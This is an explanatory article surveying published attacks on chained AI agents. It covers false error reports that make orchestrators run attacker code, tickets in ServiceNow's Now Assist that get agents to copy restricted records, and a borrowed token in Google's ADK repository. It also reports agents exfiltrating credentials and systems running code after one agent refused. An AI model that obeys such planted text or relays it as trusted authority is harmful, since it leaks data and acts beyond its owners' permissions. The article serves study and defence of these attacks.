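# Published attacks in which chained AI agents leak data or cause harm that no single agent was told to cause

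## How agents are chained, and what counts as harm from the chain

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, a database or email, to carry out a task. A multi-agent system is a group of two or more agents that affect one another's outputs through messages, shared memory or delegated tasks. Since 2024, academic and industry researchers have published attacks in which such systems leaked confidential data or took harmful actions, although no owner had told any agent to do so.

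A company might run three agents. The first reads incoming mail and reports what each message asks for. The second, the orchestrator, splits the work into tasks, assigns them and decides which agent acts next. The third can look up customer records and send email. If an outsider sends the company a message that includes, among ordinary business, a request for customer records written to look like part of the job, the first agent reports the request accurately. The orchestrator receives it in a report from an agent set up to supply such reports, so it assigns the lookup and the reply to the third agent. That agent emails the records to the outsider, using permissions the company gave it for this kind of work. Moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

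A check on any one of the three agents would probably have found nothing wrong. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and trace a similar case, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send email. The input may be allowed, the task in the middle may look reasonable, and the final action may be valid for the agent that requested it. Someone would have to follow authority and provenance (the record of where information or an instruction came from) along the whole path to see the violation. But a single agent with the mailbox, the records and permission to send might have done the same, in which case the chain would have contributed nothing.

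### Agents, orchestrators and layouts

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a chain that ordinary customers use. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and creates sub-agents, each of which does part of the task with its own tools, instructions and context window (the text a model can take in at once). The sub-agents search in parallel and return condensed findings, and the lead agent then decides whether to create more sub-agents or finish. Anthropic chose this design for performance. On an internal test, the lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a chat. The condensing matters most for security, because the lead agent plans its next step largely from reports about web pages rather than from the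 pages themselves.

Companies have widely taken up the idea. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that the median enterprise in VentureBeat's survey data runs three agent orchestration platforms at once. Yang and colleagues count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect each other. The participants may all run on the same underlying model. A planner, a critic and a verifier that are merely steps inside one participant don't count as separate participants, so a product can make several model calls without being a multi-agent system.

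A system's layout determines which agents can influence which others. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines a star as a layout in which a central orchestrator mediates all communication and the agents around it never talk directly to each other. In a chain, agents run in a fixed order and each receives the previous one's output. Sources differ on which other layouts they include. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, lists the mesh, in which agents interact without a central controller, and describes graph-based orchestration as increasingly common in production. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the directed acyclic graph, in which messages travel along one-way links that may branch and merge but never form a loop.

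*From Agents to Edges* (2026), a paper about making agents collaborate better, puts the directed graph into symbols. A link from agent u to agent v means that v reads u's message. The context C of agent v consists of the messages from all its immediate predecessors, joined end to end in a fixed order. The agent then generates its output o according to

o ~ f(b, p, x, C)

where f is the model's way of generating text, b holds the agent's fixed role instructions, p its instructions for communicating, x the information that its access rules let it see, and C the joined messages. In this scheme C is one run of text. Unless the messages themselves carry labels, nothing in it separates a sentence that began on a stranger's web page from one that began with the system's owner. The acyclic graph is also a simplification of many real systems. In Anthropic's, findings return to the lead agent and shape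 the next round of delegation, which is a loop.

Systems with the same layout can differ in how the next step is chosen. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A prompt chain is a fixed sequence in which each model call feeds the next. A router matches the input to one of several predefined tasks and invokes the worker for it. An orchestrator plans and directs the work, and a model determines how many calls the job will take. In a fixed sequence, planted text can change what an agent writes but not which agent runs next, whereas text that influences an orchestrator can change both the choice of agent and the task.

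### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

Developers usually build a prompt by joining their own instructions to content from elsewhere, and rely on the model to tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits that reliance. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model, for instance by typing into its chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a database record, without interacting with the system directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form after applications had begun to feed retrieved content to models and let them call other software.

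In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow the text as if the recruiter had written it. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an entry in a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the entry as a command. A language model has nowhere to put an equivalent barrier, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should instead limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds.

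How much a deceived model can do depends on its permissions, an idea that long predates language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

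Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the system that had licensed it, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given action. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. With these, the compiler would have written debugging output only where the user could have written it.

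A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Agents fit this description closely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents rely on its outputs. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies because their version of the flaw, unlike the classical one, has no remedy.

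Chaining agents adds steps between the person without authority and the program that has it. The acting agent in the opening case may never have seen the outsider's message. It received a task from the orchestrator, which is supposed to assign its tasks.

### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can start from. An external attacker controls only content or services outside the system, like the outsider who sent the email. A user-level attacker uses the ordinary interface with an authorised account. A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, which may be the coordinator, the router, the memory store or the component that watches for attacks.

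Each position assumes a different amount of prior access, so results from one do not transfer to another. An experiment that begins with a compromised agent does not show how the attacker compromised it, while an attack that begins with a web page has to get past every agent between the page and the harm. Even attackers in the same position, such as two member attackers, may differ in whether they can rewrite other agents' messages, alter shared memory or delegate tasks. Yang and colleagues want every threat model to state these powers and the property being protected.

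Attacks from the user's position need care to classify, because the user may want the harm. Hagag and colleagues study whether a system will refuse a harmful task from a malicious user who cannot alter the model or the system's code. This differs from a case in which text written by a stranger makes the system act against an honest user. The two cases overlap when a user has fewer permissions than the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an insider who is not in the privileged IT group and asks an update agent for a routine security patch, adding a request to delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both.

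### What the interaction contributes

Not every failure in a multi-agent system is caused by having several agents. Yang and colleagues name four roles that interaction can play, and the test for most of them is to remove the interaction and see what remains.

| Role of interaction | What happens without it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure occurs just as much | An email assistant obeys planted text whether or not it works with other agents |
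| Amplified | The failure is still possible, but less likely, narrower or less damaging | One agent saves a false instruction, and shared memory spreads it to ten |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | Two answers, each permitted alone, together disclose a secret |
| Structurally multi-agent | The property at stake no longer exists | Two agents that should bid against each other secretly collude on a price |

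These labels apply to every attack described below and depend on the evidence for the attack, not its name. The opening case could take more than one label, because the description doesn't show how a single agent with all the same permissions would have responded. If that agent would also have sent the records, the effect is inherited. If it would have recognised that the request came from a stranger and always refused, while the orchestrator complied because the request reached it inside another agent's report, the effect is composition-induced.

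An experiment could help distinguish inherited, amplified and compositional effects. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30 of 100 trials against a chain, and researchers then test a single agent with the same model, tools and planted content. About 30 successes in 100 trials would point to an inherited effect, and about 10 to an amplified one. No successes would suggest a compositional effect, but a small sample could miss a real single-agent effect. Zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 14%. Most of the relevant evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited omit the single-agent comparison. Structurally multi-agent failures, such as collusion, cannot occur with only one agent, so researchers have to keep the group and vary the relation between its agents.

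Even a matched comparison can mislead, because splitting one agent into three usually changes which agents hold which permissions and see which text. A difference in results may therefore have several causes. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what needs protecting. They count a drop in accuracy or a drift in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a property that someone has stated in advance, such as who may read a record.

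### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the most common security metric in the literature Yang and colleagues surveyed, although only 13 of the 44 evaluation works they audited compute one themselves. This rate is the share of trials in which an attack met the study's own definition of success. Studies differ in both what they count as a success and what they count as a trial. Yang and colleagues point out that 60% in one benchmark may measure a different event from 60% in another, and they ask researchers to say whether they count per agent, per message or per complete run.

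The choice of which outcomes count as harm can change a result severalfold. Hagag and colleagues consider a yes-or-no measure insufficient for multi-agent systems and sort outcomes into four categories: refusal during planning, refusal after delegation, some harmful action without completion, and completion of the harmful task. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, a system refuses 70 times, takes some harmful action without completing the task 20 times, and completes the task 10 times. The attack success rate is 10% if only completion counts and 30% if any harmful action does.

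Repetition has a similar effect. In a January 2025 technical blog post on agent hijacking, NIST, the US standards institute, advised that testing an attack over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an outsider who can send one email can generally send ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable or do not measure what they are claimed to measure. A comparison within one study, with the same tasks and the same definition of success, is therefore more useful than a ranking across several studies. Knowing how well the system does its ordinary work also helps, because agents that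 fail at most tasks will also fail at many of the attacker's.

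## False status reports that make an orchestrator run an attacker's code

An orchestrator needs to know how one task went before it assigns the next. If an agent reports that a file would not open, the orchestrator may try a different agent or method. This ability to recover from errors is much of what makes an orchestrator useful, but Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an outsider can exploit it. They placed fake error reports in files and web pages, and orchestrators tried to fix the supposed errors by having another agent run the attacker's code.

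This is control-flow hijacking, in which planted content changes which agent acts next and what it has to do. The attacker is external in Yang and colleagues' sense, and an honest user makes an ordinary request. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (Trail of Bits, 2025) later demonstrated attacks of the same class, and a follow-up by Jha and colleagues discusses defences.

### Data and metadata

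Triedman and colleagues distinguish data from metadata. Data is the material the user asked about, such as the text of a file. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator may pass data along or summarise it, but it uses metadata to decide what happens next. An attacker who can disguise text as metadata can therefore influence that decision.

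Conventional software usually separates a file's contents from the report of whether the file opened. The operating system delivers the contents through one channel and signals failure through another, so a document full of error messages still registers as opened correctly. Agents mostly report to each other in prose, so the orchestrator has to infer from the wording whether the reading agent ran into an error or is repeating an error message from the file. If the agent summarizes what it read, as the sub-agents in Anthropic's research system do, the summary may omit the words that would have shown which had happened.

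In control-flow hijacking, the agent that reads the planted text can stick to its task and faithfully report what it found. The orchestrator then receives the attacker's request from one of its own agents. Ordinary indirect prompt injection instead tries to make the reading agent abandon its task, which model developers train against. Two agents act as confused deputies in control-flow hijacking. The reading agent makes the request credible to the orchestrator, and the agent that runs code provides the permissions to carry it out.

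### An ordinary run and a hijacked run

Magentic-One, an orchestrated system in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, has the kind of layout the attack needs. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates to one agent that reads and handles files, another that writes code and a terminal agent that executes code. A user might ask such a system to summarise a file.

| Step | The file is ordinary | The file contains a false error report |
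|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary | The user asks for a summary |
| 2 | The orchestrator sends the file agent to read the file | The orchestrator sends the file agent to read the file |
| 3 | The file agent returns the contents | The file agent returns what appears to be an error and a remedy |
| 4 | The orchestrator concludes that the reading succeeded | The orchestrator concludes that the reading failed and assigns the remedy to the coding agent |
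| 5 | The orchestrator gives the user a summary | The coding agent prepares the attacker's code and the terminal agent runs it |

The file agent does the same job in both runs. The runs first differ at the fourth step, where the orchestrator's decision is understandable. Some real files can't be read without a converter or a missing piece of software, and an orchestrator that gave up at every error would be a poor assistant. But the orchestrator has no record that the suggested fix came from inside the file. With that record, it could see that the instruction to run code came from a stranger's document.

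Triedman and colleagues tested local files of this kind and a web version, in which a redirect leads the system to content the attacker controls. The web version requires less access, because the attacker doesn't have to get a file onto the user's computer.

### The attack as a changed tail

In their formal picture, Triedman and colleagues treat a multi-agent system as a graph, with an edge between any two agents that can communicate. A run of the system leaves an action trace, which is the ordered list of what the agents did in response to the user's request. An ordinary run can be written as

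a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, aₖ₊₁, …, aₙ

and a hijacked run of the same request as

a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, bₖ₊₁, …, bₘ

where aₖ is the action that brings the planted content into the system. The two traces agree up to that point. The attack replaces the tail, which may be longer or shorter than the original and may end in an action with no connection to the user's request.

The attacker adds no agents and no connections between agents. The developer allowed every call that follows the false report, so a check that only tests whether the orchestrator may call the coding agent would approve the call. This also limits the damage. The attack can't run code unless the orchestrator can reach an agent that is able to run it, and code that runs inside a closed container can only access what the container exposes.

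A file that really is corrupt can also change the tail, since the orchestrator may rightly call the coding agent to repair it, so a changed tail does not prove an attack. To separate recovery from hijacking, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts control-flow integrity, an older idea from systems security. A system has this property if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. What the agents read during a run may select among the plan's branches but may not add one. By this standard, an orchestrator that decides its next step afresh after each report is exposed from the start, because any report can add a branch.

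### How the researchers tested it

Triedman and colleagues used three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. AutoGen supplied three of the five orchestrators. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. An attack generally counted as successful if the system executed the attacker's code, but in CrewAI the researchers measured theft of data from the container where the agents worked.

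The researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times. Because a language model's output varies between runs, ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of a variant's success rate. Seven successes in ten, for example, are compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%, so published rates such as 58% and 73% must pool several variants, which makes them less sensitive to chance. Repeated runs measure how much the model's behavior varies, but they give much less evidence of how the attack would fare against other files, requests or sets of agents.

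One baseline used ordinary indirect prompt injection, with templates other researchers had published, and succeeded in 0 to 1% of trials. In the other, the user directly asked for the harmful action.

### Rates by orchestrator and model

With GPT-4o, the web version of the attack succeeded in 58, 65, 73, 62 and 90% of trials across the five orchestrators. The model was the same each time, so the 32-point gap between the lowest and highest rates must come largely from the rest of the system, including how the orchestrator plans and what its agents are set up to do. Attacks succeeded in every trial against some combinations of model and orchestrator.

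In CrewAI, data-theft rates ranged from 3% to 65% depending on the configuration. At 3%, an attacker might need dozens of attempts, whereas at 65% the first would probably work. A developer who knew only that CrewAI or GPT-4o is vulnerable would therefore know little about the risk to a particular product.

The March 2025 preprint swaps its averages for web redirects and local files on the three AutoGen orchestrators. Averaging the individual results for the four models gives 67, 70 and 77% for web redirects and, in the same order, 58, 64 and 58% for local files. Web redirects therefore did better on all three orchestrators, although the printed averages imply the opposite. This matters because the web is also the easier route for an outsider. For MetaGPT, the individual web results average 48.5%, but the preprint gives 45%.

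These slips don't affect the headline range of 58 to 90%, which comes from the GPT-4o results. Triedman and colleagues kept that range in the abstract when they presented the paper at COLM 2025, a conference on language models.

### When an agent refused and the system went ahead

In some of Triedman and colleagues' runs, one agent refused to help or flagged the code as dangerous, but the system ran the code anyway. These are perhaps the most troubling cases in the paper, because the individual model's safety training had worked.

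The distinction between data and metadata suggests why one agent's refusal or warning may not stop the attack. An orchestrator can treat a refusal as another failed step, which it is designed to work around. It can reword the task, or give it to another agent, since one agent's refusal leaves the other paths in the graph open. Unless the developer has made warnings halt the run, a warning is only more text in the orchestrator's context, next to other text that presents the code as necessary. The agent that recognises the danger may also have no control over the agent that executes the code.

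One of the transcripts comes from a trial of ordinary injection, without a false status report. It is still good evidence that a system can override a refusal, but it isn't evidence about false error messages in particular. The transcripts show that overrides happen, but not how often.

Hagag and colleagues raise a similar concern under a different threat model, in which the user is malicious. They conclude that a model that reliably refuses harmful instructions on its own may enable the same harm in a system that splits context between agents, or that separates the agents that can see the whole task from those that can act. In their setting, the orchestrator may divide a harmful request so that no agent recognises it as harmful. In the refusal cases, an agent did recognise the harm, which suggests that giving each agent more context would not be enough by itself.

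### Were the agents really immune to ordinary injection?

Triedman and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attacks work even when each agent on its own resists prompt injection, whether from the user or from planted content. If shown to hold in general, this would be strong evidence that the danger lies in the combination of agents, but the baselines support a narrower claim.

A rate of 0 to 1% shows that the systems resisted published templates, which developers may have trained their models to block. Triedman and colleagues designed their false reports for multi-agent systems, so the experiment compares a new, purpose-built attack with older, general ones. An ordinary injection designed with equal care might have succeeded more than 1% of the time.

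*TAMAS* (2025), a later benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, reports that indirect prompt injection reached an average success score of 27.4% in Magentic-One and 56.4% in a round-robin layout, where agents take turns. Scores were lower for closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, than for open ones, but still averaged 15.6% in Magentic-One and 37.6% in the round-robin layout. The benchmark has its own tasks and definition of success, so these figures don't show that the 0 to 1% baseline was wrong, but they do show that it shouldn't be treated as immunity.

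The direct requests also weaken the claim, because the Gemini models often did what the user asked even when it was harmful. Obeying a user is a different failure from obeying a stranger's web page, but it shows that these models did not reliably refuse the action itself. The attack only had to make the request appear to come from someone entitled to make it. A successful attack on Gemini therefore can't count as a group doing what its members would have refused to do.

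Neither baseline gave the false error report to a single agent that could both read the file and run code. Such an agent might also have believed the report and run the remedy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect is inherited, amplified or composition-induced.

The contrast within the study does hold up. False status reports often succeeded in more than half of the trials and the known templates in almost none, a gap too large to be due to chance. A developer who finds a system safe against familiar injections has therefore learned very little about how it will respond to a false error.

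### Tests on later models

Google shut down two of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on September 29, 2025, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment through its service. Researchers have since tested related attacks on newer models, but they measured stolen data, crashed runs or false beliefs, whereas Triedman and colleagues mostly measured code execution.

The closest attack is one that Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, classify as a control-flow hijack. A user asks a CrewAI system to buy a product and, if anything goes wrong, to look online for a known fix and apply it. The shop returns an error at checkout. On a forum, the system finds a planted post whose supposed fix is to send the user's session credentials, which keep the user logged in to the shop, to a site the attacker controls. The error is real within the test and only the remedy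 is false, whereas in the 2025 attack both were false. The user has also told the system to follow advice from forums, which makes the attacker's job easier than it would be with a plain shopping request.

Malla and Siby compared a single agent with all the tools to a team of seven agents, using the same task, model and browser for both. Each row below covers 36 trials of the single agent and 36 of the team. An attack succeeded if the attacker received the exact session credentials. The counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

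| Model | Team of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 (58%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 (75%) | 19 (53%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 (67%) | 21 (58%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 (47%) | 27 (75%) |

The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be chance, and the pooled figures understate it. They include the third of trials that used extra safety instructions, which brought this model's rate to zero in both layouts. In the other 24 trials in each layout, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against the team and 8% against the single agent. For GPT-5.4 the gap is only three trials, which is too small to mean much.

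GPT-5.2 appears to be safer in a team, but mostly because the team makes mistakes. Malla and Siby read the logs of failed attacks on the GPT teams and found that in 22 of 26 cases, an agent had wrongly concluded that a tool it needed was unavailable, when the tool was available elsewhere in the team. These attacks failed because the team couldn't complete the attacker's task, and the same mistake would presumably disrupt legitimate tasks too.

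The team was vulnerable partly because the agent that handled files lost its context when it returned control. It had saved the session data itself, and at that point it had the information needed to recognise the file as sensitive. When another agent later asked it to upload the file, the request looked like a routine one from within the team.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of its 72 trials across both layouts, yet 23 trials ended with the attacker stealing credentials. At most about four trials lacked a warning, so the user was warned in at least 19 of the 23 thefts. Malla and Siby looked for the warning in the system's final answer, which came after the attacker had the credentials.

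They also built an attack in which a false status report changes only the order of work. A reviews site displays a message that a pending item belongs to another agent, which must deal with it before anyone can read the reviews. The agent reading the message hands the task back to the agent that delegated it, the two requests wait on each other, and the run crashes. The attack needs at least two agents, because one has to hand the task to another. Over 36 trials per model, this happened in 83% of trials with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4, and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The crash leaks no data, but the attack shows that planted text can control which agent acts next, even on models released well after GPT-4o.

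Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a hijack on GPT-5.2 in which a user asks an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent queries the database, the orchestrator summarises the result, and a notification agent sends it. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to also send the information to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as they did without the instruction, but the notification agent sent the Slack message and then emailed the outsider.

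Each of the three agents was running CaMeL, a defence that lets a model plan only from trusted instructions. The defence worked for the first two agents. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's instruction, so the planted text reached that agent as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The demonstration gives no success rate, and its planted text was a plain instruction rather than a false error report. It confirms that text can gain authority by passing from one agent to another, which the 2025 attack relied on, but not that false error reports are especially effective.

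*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a lower success rate in a broader test, where attacks that manipulate the orchestrator of a six-agent system succeeded 28% of the time. These attacks include planted instructions that make the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent, such as a compliance task to a coding agent without compliance safeguards. They also include corrupted results that spoil the orchestrator's final answer. The paper ranks this category highest for impact per successful attack, because one compromised agent makes the whole system fail.

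The experiment with the most recent models used a forged correction, which resembles a false status report in that it is a claim about whether other information is still valid. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code, a coding product that people already use, with Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its sub-agents. When Opus 5 read the stored information itself, it adopted the forged correction in 31 of 180 tasks (17%). When it had to delegate the reading to Haiku 4.5, the system adopted the correction in 128 of 180 (71%). The researchers' only change to the product was to make the orchestrator delegate. Delegation also meant that a weaker model did the reading, and the paper attributes the higher error rate to the weakest agent in the system.

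## Low-privilege agents that enlist more powerful ones in company software

Some company software lets an agent that can't finish a job find another agent that can. In second-order prompt injection, an attacker can exploit this by planting text that gives the first agent a job beyond its permissions, so that it passes the job to an agent with more authority. This overlaps with control-flow hijacking, but the attacker doesn't have to fake an error, only request something that a better-equipped agent can do.

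### The ServiceNow tickets

ServiceNow sells software in which companies record IT problems as tickets and assign them to staff. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack that its researcher Aaron Costello had demonstrated on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Agents in Now Assist can find each other if three conditions hold, and by default all three did. The underlying model has to support discovery, as both available models did. The agents have to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents deployed to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant, in one team. Each agent also has to be discoverable, which was the default for published agents. A company could therefore link an agent that reads tickets to one that edits records without intending to.

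Two background components make the connection. One manages the flow of information and delegates tasks. The other, which ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator, only searches the team for the most suitable agent, so it does less than a typical orchestrator.

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of records. Costello also set up an ordinary user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, Costello created a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into it. When the administrator had the first agent work on the new ticket, that agent enlisted the second, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the new one. The ordinary user could then read them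 there.

The access rules worked as designed. They stopped the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket but let the agent open it, because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation. That was the administrator, who had not written the instructions and had no reason to know they were there. In other tests, planted text led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Costello also used the attack to email the contents of records to an outside address where the system could send external email.

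Costello kept ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on throughout. AppOmni doesn't explain exactly how the planted text got past it, and says only that such protection means little when an agent can take sensitive actions by itself on behalf of a powerful user. The filter may have missed the text, or it may never have checked what one agent passed to the other. Human approval would have been a more dependable barrier, since the attacks worked only when the agents' tools could run without it.

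ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended these behaviours, and it updated its documentation. That reply has some merit, because agents that are supposed to cooperate have to be able to find each other, and customers can change every setting involved. A setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval is also off by default. But customers can only change settings they know about, and according to AppOmni, many didn't realise that their agents shared a team.

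AppOmni has a commercial interest in reporting this attack, since its article also promotes AgentGuard, a product it sells to monitor agents for this kind of behaviour. A ServiceNow customer could still check the demonstration, because the article names the agents and settings. The article gives no number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

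Costello didn't compare the pair with a single agent either. The editing agent could read and update tickets, so it might have done the copying alone if the administrator had given it the new ticket directly. Discovery mattered in the demonstration because it gave the summarising agent, which a company might reasonably have considered harmless, a way to change records.

### A public agent with a project member's token

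In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) of Pillar Security described a similar weakness in a code repository that Google was actively using. The repository holds the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. The kit has been downloaded more than 90 million times, according to *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the case.

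Google ran two kinds of agent in the repository. A public-facing agent read new bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), including those from strangers. A more powerful agent was meant to take commands only from people the project trusted. But the public-facing agent posted its comments using a personal access token that belonged to a project member with elevated rights. Any command it posted therefore appeared to come from that member and triggered the powerful agent. The files describing this arrangement were public, so an outsider could study it.

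In the attack, an outsider submits a pull request that mixes a genuine fix with malicious code. The text of a second pull request then leads the public-facing agent to call the powerful one. The record then looks as if a person requested a review and Google's Gemini model checked and approved the code, although no maintainer had done anything.

The researchers showed that they could steal a token that allowed changes to pull requests. The token alone would not have let them put malicious code into the kit, because a maintainer still had to accept the code by hand. Google declined to pay a bounty, saying the attack depended on social engineering (deceiving a person), but it credited the researchers and tightened the repository's security. Google also deleted the vulnerable workflows, according to *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry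 in the OECD's incident monitor.

Both products based access on the account behind the request, which was legitimate, regardless of who had written the text that led to the request. Pillar Security's researchers think a separate bot account for the public-facing agent would have prevented most of the attack on Google's repository. This conventional fix suggests that the failure had as much to do with how Google assigned credentials as with the model's inability to recognise a planted instruction.

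### Do models trust other agents more than people?

A recruited agent might accept a bad request simply because its permissions allow it, or because it judges requests from other agents less carefully. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried three ways of making each of 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, install malicious software on a test machine.

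| Route | Models that installed the software at least once |
|---|---|
| A user asks the agent directly | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| The agent retrieves a document with hidden instructions | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| One agent retrieves the document and passes the command to a second agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the third route, the first agent answers the user's questions and cannot run commands, but it has information that the second agent can. Whenever an attack succeeded by the second or third route, the user still got a correct answer to the original question, so nothing in the reply would have aroused suspicion.

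The counts reported by Lupinacci and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Only one model, Llama 4, refused instructions from a person but obeyed them from another agent. Three models (Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) refused the hidden instructions but obeyed the agent. Even if the route by which instructions arrived had no effect, three models that responded differently to the two routes would all differ in the same direction by chance one time in four.

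At least one later survey cites more striking figures from this research, 82.4% for requests from another agent and about 41% for direct requests. Neither figure appears in the results of the paper's latest version, and neither is possible with 18 models. They match 14 and 7 out of 17 models, so they probably come from an earlier round of testing.

The definition of success also hides differences between the routes. A model counted as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts worked (six prompts, each run up to three times), so a model that rarely obeyed could get the same label as one that always did. Results for a single prompt are more informative. With one of the six, the attack succeeded against all 18 models when it came through another agent, but in only 28 of 36 cases (78%, calculated from the published rates) through the other two routes combined.

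That gap is important, but trust may not be the cause. The second agent's only role was to carry out what the first agent sent and return the result. The command also reached it without the insistent wording that had surrounded it in the document, and that wording may have alerted the models that refused. The experiment therefore changed the sender, the agent's role and the phrasing at once. A cleaner test would send identical text to the same agent and vary only whether it appeared to come from a person or another agent.

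In one follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues, adding an agent made the system safer. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. Direct requests and hidden instructions could still get the attacker's command through this tool, but sending the command through another agent failed with all three models, because the second agent picked out the address it needed and dropped the rest. With a single-purpose tool that had more options, the route through another agent worked again on all three.

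Five models identified the direct request as malicious and still carried it out. Lupinacci and colleagues think the models took having a tool as permission to use it. If so, the same tendency could explain much of the obedience between agents, even if agents place no special trust in each other. The researchers gave the agents only brief, general security instructions to test the models' own safeguards, so a company that wrote stricter instructions might see fewer attacks succeed.

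### The effect of an agent's displayed brand

An orchestrator often chooses among sub-agents using the information the system displays about them, such as each one's model and that model's maker. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether false labels can change which sub-agent the orchestrator chooses. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks. They ran it on 16 combinations of orchestrating model and surrounding software and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

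Each task has four sub-agents. One has a risky goal hidden from the orchestrator, such as following an attacker's instructions or ignoring a danger, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so harm can occur only through a sub-agent it has authorised.

When the labels correctly showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, it did so in 74.6%. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the system's final action, which the risky answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with correct labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

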